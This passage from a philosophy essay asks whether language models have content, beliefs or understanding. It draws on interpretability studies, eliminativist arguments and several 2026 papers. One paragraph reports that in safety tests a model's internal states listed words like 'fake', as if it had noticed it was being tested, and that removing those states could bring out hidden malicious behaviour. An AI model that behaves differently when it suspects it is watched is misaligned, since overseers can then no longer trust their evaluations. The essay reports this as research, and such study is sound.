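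Later work partly strengthened and partly weakened this result. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that Neel Nanda and colleagues got linear probes to work almost perfectly by labelling discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white. In 2025 Yuan and Søgaard found similar internal representations of the board in larger and newer models. But Nanda's team also found that the network seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last moves of a game, perhaps because shortcuts were easier by then. Another group found that the network relied largely on a collection of narrow rules, such as one that updates particular squares when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied.

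On Shea's account, the network represents the state of the game. Training preserved the relevant activations because they helped to produce legal moves, and they helped because they corresponded to the board. Li and colleagues also edited the activations to match boards that no series of legal moves can produce, and the network produced moves that were legal on those boards too. Someone could object that the activations are only about the text, since the moves so far determine what is on the board, but it's hard to see how activations that match an impossible board could be a summary of those moves.

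One version of the network learned only from random games generated by a computer, with no physical discs, so it doesn't follow that the activations are about discs. That version's states are about positions in a game, as a chess player's thoughts may be when she plays blindfold.

Dennett would look at the network's play and probably credit it with very few beliefs, since it only lists legal moves. Strawson would say that without experience, nothing in the network is about anything. Rosenberg could accept every measurement and still call the result a correlation. The later findings are of the same kind, so they give Strawson and Rosenberg no reason to change their minds.

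### Concepts

Beckmann and Queloz hold that understanding consists in seeing connections, and distinguish three kinds of understanding. Understanding a concept means connecting different descriptions of the same thing. Understanding the state of the world means connecting concepts into facts, such as Marie Curie being a physicist, and keeping track when the facts change, as the Othello network does. Understanding a principle means connecting many facts through a rule from which they all follow.

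Their main example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the patterns overlap. To separate the patterns, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activations from a few items in a long list. They then look at which texts activate each item, called a feature.

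Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. Only this bridge activated the feature fully, though others might activate it weakly. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The intervention matters because sparse autoencoders can pick up statistical artefacts or split one concept into several features.

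The bridge affects this feature only through words and pictures, which suggests that the feature is about those instead. Fodor considered the same worry about horses, which might affect our thoughts only through how they look, and answered that we can recognise horses in more than one way. The feature fits that answer well, since it responds to many descriptions in many languages. It is less clear that the feature is about the bridge on Neander's theory, which ties content to what a system can respond to. On either theory the feature isn't a belief, because a concept on its own is neither true nor false.

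### Facts and steps of reasoning

Information about where places are helps in predicting text about them. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes that recovered the coordinates of cities and landmarks, and the dates of events, from the activations of Llama-2, a model trained only on text. The model therefore has something like a map. Under a theory that requires only matching structure, this would count as a representation, but Shea would also require evidence that the model uses the map, which probes can't provide.

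Anthropic's researchers came closer to showing that a model uses its internal states in 2025, when they traced how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another as it produces an answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". As Goldstein and Levinstein report, the tracing also showed that the model used the same core features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, with separate machinery for producing the answer in each language. When it wrote poetry, it activated features for possible rhymes before it began the line that would end with one.

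Fodor thought that mental representations should cause one another in ways that follow ordinary reasoning, as the model's steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin do. These steps also make the rival view, that the states concern only which words go together, harder to state simply, because the word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's states are plainly about text, though. The model tracks how many characters it has written on a line so that it can start a new line in time, and some of its features are active only at certain positions in the line, much like a rat's place cells. On Shea's account, this is a good case of a model representing its position in a text.

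### A principle for adding on a circle

The best example of a principle comes from a much smaller network, which Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. This means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more, so 55 + 71 = 13. They gave it only part of the addition table. At first it memorised those sums and got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, it got nearly all of the others right.

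The network had come to treat each number as an angle, with 113 steps in a full turn. The angle for 55 is about 175 degrees and the angle for 71 is about 226. Together they make 401 degrees, which is the same position as 41 degrees, the angle for 13. To add a and b, the network gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five different values of k. Every term is largest when c is correct. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 12 would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, which is too close to be reliable. With k = 40, it would score about −0.61. Adding several terms therefore makes the right answer stand out.

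Nanda and colleagues disabled different parts of the network at different stages of training and found that this method had developed gradually while the network still relied mainly on memorised answers. The sudden improvement came as training removed those answers. It happened only when the training procedure penalised large connection strengths, which favours simpler solutions.

I think this is very good evidence of understanding, in the sense of grasping how the facts of a subject are connected, but poor evidence of aboutness. Positions on a wheel with 113 teeth follow the same rules as the numbers do, and the training would have been identical if the examples had recorded such a wheel. If the network's states are about numbers rather than wheels, that is because of how people use its symbols, so this part of their content looks derived.

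### Several mechanisms at once

Large models rarely rely on a single method. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining several calculations, whereas a person working on paper would add the units, carry one and add the tens. One calculation gives a total of roughly 92, another gives an ending of 95, and a third gives a last digit of 5. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model uses one pathway that makes the names of all sports more likely and another that links Jordan to basketball.

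The mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the premises can outweigh it. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that begins "All apples are vegetations" than one of the same form that begins "All apples are edible fruits". People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can notice a shortcut, override it and look for one principle that covers all the cases.

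Kripke's question about the adding machine applies here too, since none of the parts that handle 36 + 59 adds by itself. But training kept those parts because together they produced correct sums, so under a theory based on functions, a wrong total can still count as a mistake.

### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a study of a different set of internal states. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it. For each layer l, they calculated

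Jₗ = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)]

where h(l, t) is the list of activations at layer l and position t, and t′ is that position or any later one. In words, this is how much a small change in the middle of the network affects what comes out at the end, now or later. They averaged it over 1,000 texts, so that it would capture what a state generally disposes the model to say and not what it happens to lead to in one passage. By applying the result to a new set of activations, they got a ranked list of words.

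When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But the words their method listed for the model's internal states included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". When the researchers suppressed the states that the method picks out, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that once "France" is active among these states, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent.

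In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the lists, as if the model had registered that it was in a test. Removing the corresponding internal states could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. This intervention shows that the states could affect the model's behaviour, as well as that the words could be read from them.

The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists make little sense in roughly the first third of the network. Most of the evidence comes from the company that makes the model, though outsiders have started to examine it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that the study changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

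Gurnee and colleagues compare these states to a global workspace, which in one theory of the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences, so someone who thinks content comes from experience has no reason to count the states as being about anything. On Shea's account, many of the states probably are about something, because the model uses them to get things right. The method defines each state by the word it prompts, so the state for "France" might be about the word rather than the country. The model also uses that state to find France's capital, currency and continent, which is evidence against this, since someone who knew only the word couldn't find them. But a critic can reply that the model has learned which other words go with "France".

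### Whether a network has separate beliefs

Most of these studies identify individual concepts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that to explain what a system does, we also need to know its propositional attitudes. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even when we know the full proposition, we still need to know whether the system treats it as a fact, a goal or a supposition, because believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from aiming to cause one.

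Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which would record a system's most relevant attitudes over time. He expects a network's active judgements to show up in its activations and its standing beliefs in its connection strengths. The lists from Gurnee and colleagues are a small step towards such a log. But the word "fake" in a list could be part of a belief that the situation is fake, or only of a suspicion, and we can't tell which from the list.

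Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in 1990 that certain neural networks do not store beliefs as separate states. A hidden code that kept the beliefs separate would undermine their argument. Researchers using sparse autoencoders have found something like this code for concepts, since they can change one feature even though it shares its units with many others. The Dallas experiment also answers the kind of question that Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought made no sense for such a network, which is whether it used one stored fact or another.

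Some evidence suggests that models store whole facts as well. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a GPT model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, with little effect on what it said about other landmarks. Later tests showed that such edits often fail to change the model's answers about things that should follow from the new fact. A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would also stop expecting to see it from a boat on the Seine. So storing information across many connections doesn't rule out separate beliefs, but nobody has yet shown that a model's stored facts depend on one another as a person's beliefs do.

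Chalmers allows for "generalized propositional attitudes" as well as everyday beliefs. These include map-like states and even a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees. Researchers can therefore study a machine's attitudes without deciding whether it has a mind. Paul Churchland could also welcome a successful thought log, since its entries needn't be beliefs in the everyday sense.

### Goldstein and Levinstein on representation and action

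Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the five conditions that leading physical theories place on representation: internal states must carry information, cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, match the structure of what they represent, and arise through some process of selection. Besides the studies of Othello, modular addition and Claude 3.5 Haiku, they cite an experiment with GPT-3, which had learned only from text. Given examples that matched shades of red with the numbers computers use for colours, GPT-3 could work out numbers for shades of blue. The experimenters also rotated the whole colour scale to make sure that GPT-3 wasn't just recalling numbers it had read.

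If any of these theories is right, this is a strong case that models represent something, but it is weaker evidence of what they represent. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that matching structure alone doesn't settle what a model represents, and the frog example shows that selection may not settle it either. They also set aside theories on which content depends on consciousness or is a basic fact, because it is hard to say whether a machine could have content on either view.

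Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, because these have to work together to produce action. Small changes in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, and they call this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that it has a psychology. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads it to say different things to different people.

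Models that write software now plan long tasks, run tests and change the plan when something fails, which looks like acting on beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein object that the user sets the goals and that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. I don't find either point very persuasive. A soldier wants to carry out someone else's orders, and a man who can't form new memories still believes that his kettle is hot. Their other worry seems more serious. If training, instructions and the wording of a request all push the model toward different goals, there may be no set of goals that predicts what it does. On Dennett's view, the model would then lack beliefs and desires, however well its internal states represent the world.

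### Failures, and success in mathematics

Much of the evidence against understanding comes from cases in which a model passes a test and then fails a slightly different one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes an example from Tomer Ullman in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could predict that she would expect chocolate, but in examples where the bag was transparent, it could fail to account for her seeing the popcorn. In 2025, however, another group found that many such errors went away if the question spelled out what a transparent bag lets you see. Those errors came from how the model handled transparency rather than how it handled beliefs.

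In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues reported a similar gap between defining a concept and applying it. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. A correct definition is usually good evidence that a person can use the concept, but a model may produce the definition and the poem through separate mechanisms.

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show that the best models of 2026 fail in the same way. Such failures can disappear quickly. In *Claude Opus 5*, the ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026) gives that model a verified score of 97.5 per cent on the original ARC puzzles, which are visual puzzles in which you have to work out a new rule from a few examples. Beckmann and Queloz's claim that models have trouble with ARC is therefore out of date for those puzzles. But the mixture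 of mechanisms gives some reason to expect that newer models will also have odd gaps.

By 2026 the best models were also solving nearly every problem in some tests of research-level mathematics. If the problems are new, a model can't have looked up the answers, so these scores are good evidence that it grasps some of the structure of mathematics. On Dennett's view, they are also more reason to treat the model as a believer, at least about mathematics.

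The scores provide much less evidence about aboutness. A simple program can check a fully formal proof by the shapes of the symbols, so mathematics is the subject in which the man in Searle's Chinese room could get furthest without knowing what anything meant. Numbers also don't cause anything, and theories that explain content by causes have trouble explaining how even people think about numbers. A score also doesn't show whether a model used one principle or many shortcuts. To find out, researchers would have to trace how a large model proves a theorem in as much detail as Nanda and colleagues achieved for a one-layer network.

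## What would be left of genuine understanding if nothing had content

Content eliminativists can use their view that nothing is about anything to argue against understanding in general:

1. Whatever understands something has states with content.
2. No state of anything has content.

Therefore, neither people nor machines understand anything.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and Rosenberg defends the second premise at length. The first is hard to deny when understanding means grasping words, because to understand a sentence is to know what it is about. It also seems right for grasping a subject, if that means representing how the facts are connected. But the word has looser senses too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* contrasts human understanding with "functional understanding", which requires only using information well. If "information" means only a change in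 probabilities, as it does for Rosenberg, people and machines could both understand in this sense even if nothing had content.

If the argument works, it removes one reason for ranking people above machines. Searle said that he knew the English story was about a hamburger, whereas the Chinese symbols meant nothing to him. If nobody's thoughts are about hamburgers, that difference disappears. It doesn't follow that machines can do whatever people do, just as the lack of a vital spirit in both dogs and clocks doesn't mean that clocks can reproduce.

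The argument also undercuts a common prediction about AI. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) denies that the question is only about words, noting that people who say AI can't really think often infer that it will fail when it has to reason through a problem unlike any it has seen. If nothing has content, a lack of content can't be the reason to expect this failure, because people lack it too and often handle new problems well.

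### What could replace the contrast

Suppose a patient asks whether she can take a certain antibiotic with her cholesterol tablets. A pharmacist, a language model and a table of drug pairs all give the answer no. All three are correct, because the antibiotic blocks a liver enzyme that breaks down the cholesterol drug. An eliminativist can't say that only the pharmacist knows what she is talking about, but he can still look for differences in how the three get their answers and what they do afterwards.

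The pharmacist and the table differ in how they handle new cases. A table covering every pair of 2,000 drugs needs 1,999,000 entries, so unlike Block's lookup machine, it would be easy to build. But many patients take more than two drugs, and covering every set of three would take about 1.3 billion entries. The table also has nothing on a drug that came out last week. The pharmacist can find out which enzyme breaks the new drug down and work out what the antibiotic will do to it. Asking the model about a drug that came out after its training ended could test whether it can do this too.

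Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to measure this difference. The "intelligence density" of a system S is

I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S)

where N is the number of different answers it can give, not counting any that someone could predict from the others, and C is the length in bits of a full description of the system. A table of the 100 products of single digits takes about 700 bits, so it scores about 0.01, and larger tables score even less. A program of, say, 1,000 bits that could multiply numbers of any length would score only 0.007 on single digits but about 6.6 on thousand-digit numbers. For Choi, a system knows a subject if the number of answers it can give grows without limit while its description stays the same length. If the description has to grow along with the answers, the system has only memorised them.

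The formula counts different answers, whether or not they are correct. Choi adds that an answer is correct only relative to a specified domain, and thinks Kripke's problem disappears once someone specifies one. But Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes it true that this person specified addition rather than quaddition. An eliminativist may find it easier to explain correctness in advice about drugs than in sums, because he can judge the advice by whether the patients who act on it stay well.

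The three also differ in how their errors get corrected. If a patient falls ill after following the pharmacist's advice, the pharmacist can find out why and change her advice about every drug that the same enzyme breaks down. The table will give the same wrong answer until somebody edits it, and changing one entry leaves the others as they were. A model may correct itself when a user objects, but it may repeat the mistake in the next conversation unless it keeps a record or its makers retrain it.

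The pharmacist presumably also has internal states that vary with the facts about enzymes and help produce her advice. Researchers could look for such states in the model and alter them, as they did when they replaced Texas with California. If the model then changed its advice about all the drugs that depend on one enzyme, and no others, it would be using an internal state that the table lacks.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that people differ from language models in kind and not just in degree, because people have bodies, take part in shared practices and are accountable for what they say. An eliminativist can accept some of these differences. For example, a pharmacist can lose her licence, which probably makes her check more carefully. But her accountability doesn't explain how she works out what a new drug will do.

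### Whether the replacements are content under another name

If these replacements fully explain why the pharmacist gives good advice, a teleosemanticist will say that they are what he means by content. The pharmacist has states that match the facts about drugs, her advice works because they match, and when they don't, she gives bad advice. Rosenberg already accepts much of this, including Shea's description of the brain, and he concedes that the attempt to explain content by functions "did come close". If the two sides agree about which states match which facts and what the states do, the eliminativist's denial of content begins to look verbal, like a dispute over whether Pluto is a planet between people who agree about its size and orbit.

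If the replacements leave something unexplained, the eliminativist must say what is missing. He can't say the missing thing would help explain the pharmacist's advice, because he thinks the activity of her brain cells already explains it.

He could reply that explaining everything people once attributed to content is different from explaining content. Historians can explain why villagers accused certain women of witchcraft, and doctors can explain the illnesses that the villagers blamed on them. Nobody concludes from this that witches were real but had no magic. On this view, the pharmacist's brain has no state with one exact proposition as its content, and she never needed one.

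This reply is reasonable, but it works only if exactness is as essential to content as magic is to witches. A witch without magic can't make a cow ill, but the pharmacist's state can still be wrong about the antibiotic even if it has no single exact content, and when it is right, that helps explain why her patients stay well. These two features are most of what people wanted from content.

Rosenberg's own standard makes his position harder to defend. He says that eliminativists must be scientific realists. They can admit that Dennett's intentional stance is useful, but they can't accept a hypothesis merely because it is useful. Yet if the pharmacist's advice works because her states match the enzyme, a realist has good reason to accept that the match is real. Rosenberg can accept this and still refuse to call the match content, but then his disagreement is about how to use the word "content".

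He disagrees more substantially with people who defend beliefs. Like Churchland, he thinks folk psychology has hardly improved since ancient times, and he adds that its predictions get worse as they cover more people, greater distances and longer periods. If he is right, a mature science of the brain will have no use for "believes that", whereas people who defend beliefs expect at least some of them to survive. Research could settle this, and it might turn out that Shea is right about rats and Rosenberg is right about beliefs.

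### "It only predicts the next word"

Someone could dismiss the pharmacist's apparent understanding as only neurons firing, just as people often dismiss a model's as only next-word prediction. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that we can describe human agency, too, as a collection of "dumb" probabilistic processes. Goldstein and Levinstein add that people do a lot of statistical learning, and no one concludes from this that they understand nothing.

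Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine arguments of this kind in *Deflating Deflationism*. They say that an explanation that doesn't mention mental states can replace one that does only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the one without mental states is better.

The claim that a model "only predicts the next word" usually fails the first condition, because it describes the model's task without explaining how the model does it. For example, a model that has to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" might predict the next word by reasoning logically.

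The slogan often fails the second condition too. It is simpler than an explanation that mentions mental states, but it fits any output a model could produce, so it doesn't help us predict which one we will get. By contrast, suppose a model correctly predicts where someone will look for an object that was moved while she was out of the room. If it succeeded because it can work out what people believe, it should also pass other tests of that ability.

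The comparison with neurons is inexact because "it is only neurons firing" describes what the parts of a brain do. The closest parallel for a model is "it is only multiplying matrices". A model's early training rewards predicting the next word, so the closest parallel in people is leaving descendants, which evolution rewards. We can't tell from either of these what abilities the process produced.

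More specific explanations can compete. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a model that says it has feelings. Its training text is full of people describing theirs, so it would probably write such things whether or not it felt anything. Similarly, if a model copied its warning about the antibiotic from a website, we don't need to suppose that it worked anything out. But to show that it copied the warning, we have to find out where that particular answer came from.

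Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss attempts to debunk claims that a model understands by pointing to its mistakes. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that she memorised the answers. A single failure is weaker evidence against understanding. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may have received the word in three pieces, without direct access to the letters. People make odd mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

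Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that models may have F-beliefs, named after Jerry Fodor. An F-belief has a content and helps cause behaviour in the way beliefs usually do, but it may lack the self-awareness and emotion that go with human beliefs. Rosenberg would reject even F-beliefs, because they have contents. The comparison with neurons is a problem only for those who want to debunk models' beliefs but not people's, and Rosenberg is willing to debunk both.

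*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) raises a similar problem for Emily Bender and her colleagues, who in 2021 called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that readers tend to find coherent meaning in a text whether or not it is there. The paper objects that this reasoning, taken far enough, implies that what people say also has meaning only in the eye of the beholder. An eliminativist would go further and say that the beholder's thoughts have no meaning either.

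### Two papers from 2026 on original and derived aboutness

Rosenberg and Choi both treat people and machines alike, but Rosenberg denies that either has content, while Choi grants intentionality to both. Choi also rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for both brains and silicon. In Choi's view, a system has intentionality if a fixed, finite mechanism lets it produce correct answers across a whole subject, whatever the system is made of.

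Choi reaches this result by redefining intentionality, and calls it "a competing frame rather than a refutation" of Searle. Choi also separates knowing from understanding, connects understanding with how a system acquires and changes its mechanisms, and leaves it to later work. So Choi can say that a model knows multiplication, but not whether the model understands it.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, keeps the distinction and denies that language models have any intrinsic intentionality. If a thermometer shows 22°C in a colder room, Keshet says, it has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, because the thought means something to her. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer in this respect and concludes that they can't be morally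 responsible for what they write.

Part of the case is that "probabilistic input-output mappings" learned from data fully characterise how models work. This debunking argument has the usual weakness. Even if we could fully describe a pharmacist's brain as turning inputs into outputs with certain probabilities, that wouldn't show that she means nothing by her advice. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, and so has to say which physical feature brains have and models lack. One suggestion is contact with the world through the senses. Some models take in images and sound, but Keshet replies by citing studies in which such models relied too heavily on text, a problem engineers might fix.

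A better contrast is that a model may argue for keeping promises in one conversation and for breaking them in another without reconciling the two, though people don't always reconcile their conflicting answers either. An eliminativist could also use this contrast, because we can see from a system's behavior whether it reconciles its answers.

### What each view says about the three answers

The pharmacist, the model and the table gave the same correct answer about the antibiotic. The main views judge them as follows:

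| View | Pharmacist | Language model | Lookup table | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quine and Kripke's sceptic | No fact settles exactly what she means | The same | The same | No observation |
| Dennett | Has beliefs about drugs | Has them if attributing them predicts its answers well | Has none | How it answers new questions |
| Searle | Understands | Doesn't understand just by running a program | Doesn't understand | Evidence that the machine has the relevant powers of a brain |
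| Paul Churchland | Represents drugs but has no beliefs | May do the same | Has no internal map of drugs | The discovery of states much like beliefs |
| Teleosemantics | Has states about drugs | Has them if training kept states because they matched the facts about drugs | Has meaningful entries but no thoughts | Tracing or altering the states behind an answer |
| Content comes from consciousness | Understands | Understands only if it has the right experiences | Doesn't understand | Evidence about consciousness |
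| Rosenberg | Has no content | The same | The same | A physical theory that gives states exact contents |
| Choi | Knows the subject if one mechanism covers new cases | The same | Has only memorised | Answers beyond anything stored |
| Keshet | Means what she says and can answer for it | Has only derived aboutness | The same | Perhaps a model that stood by its answers as commitments |

Whether an answer has meaning is a separate question from whether its source understands. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from intentions implies that the table's "no" has meaning, because someone wrote it as a warning, while the model's "no" has none. Grindrod uses Millikan's theory to argue that a model's words have meaning. But Freire and colleagues point out that even if he is right, this doesn't show that the model has any mental states.

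Suppose the patient now asks about the drug that came out last week, and both the pharmacist and the model correctly work out what the antibiotic will do to it. Dennett and Choi would count this in the model's favour. A teleosemanticist would still want to know which internal states produced the answer. Searle and those who think content comes from consciousness would not change their minds, because both accept that a machine without understanding could give correct answers. Rosenberg would say that neither answer was about the drug, but he could still advise the patient not to rely on the table.

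Rapaport (2026) argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent. For the patient, it matters more whether the answer would still be right if she mentioned her kidney disease. Chen, Grimm and colleagues note in *Machine understanding* that people use evidence about what machines understand to support claims about how safe the machines are. An eliminativist can restate many of those claims as claims about reliability. A hospital could test the pharmacist, the model and the table on new drugs, three-drug combinations and patients with failing kidneys, and the eliminativist could accept the results like anyone else.
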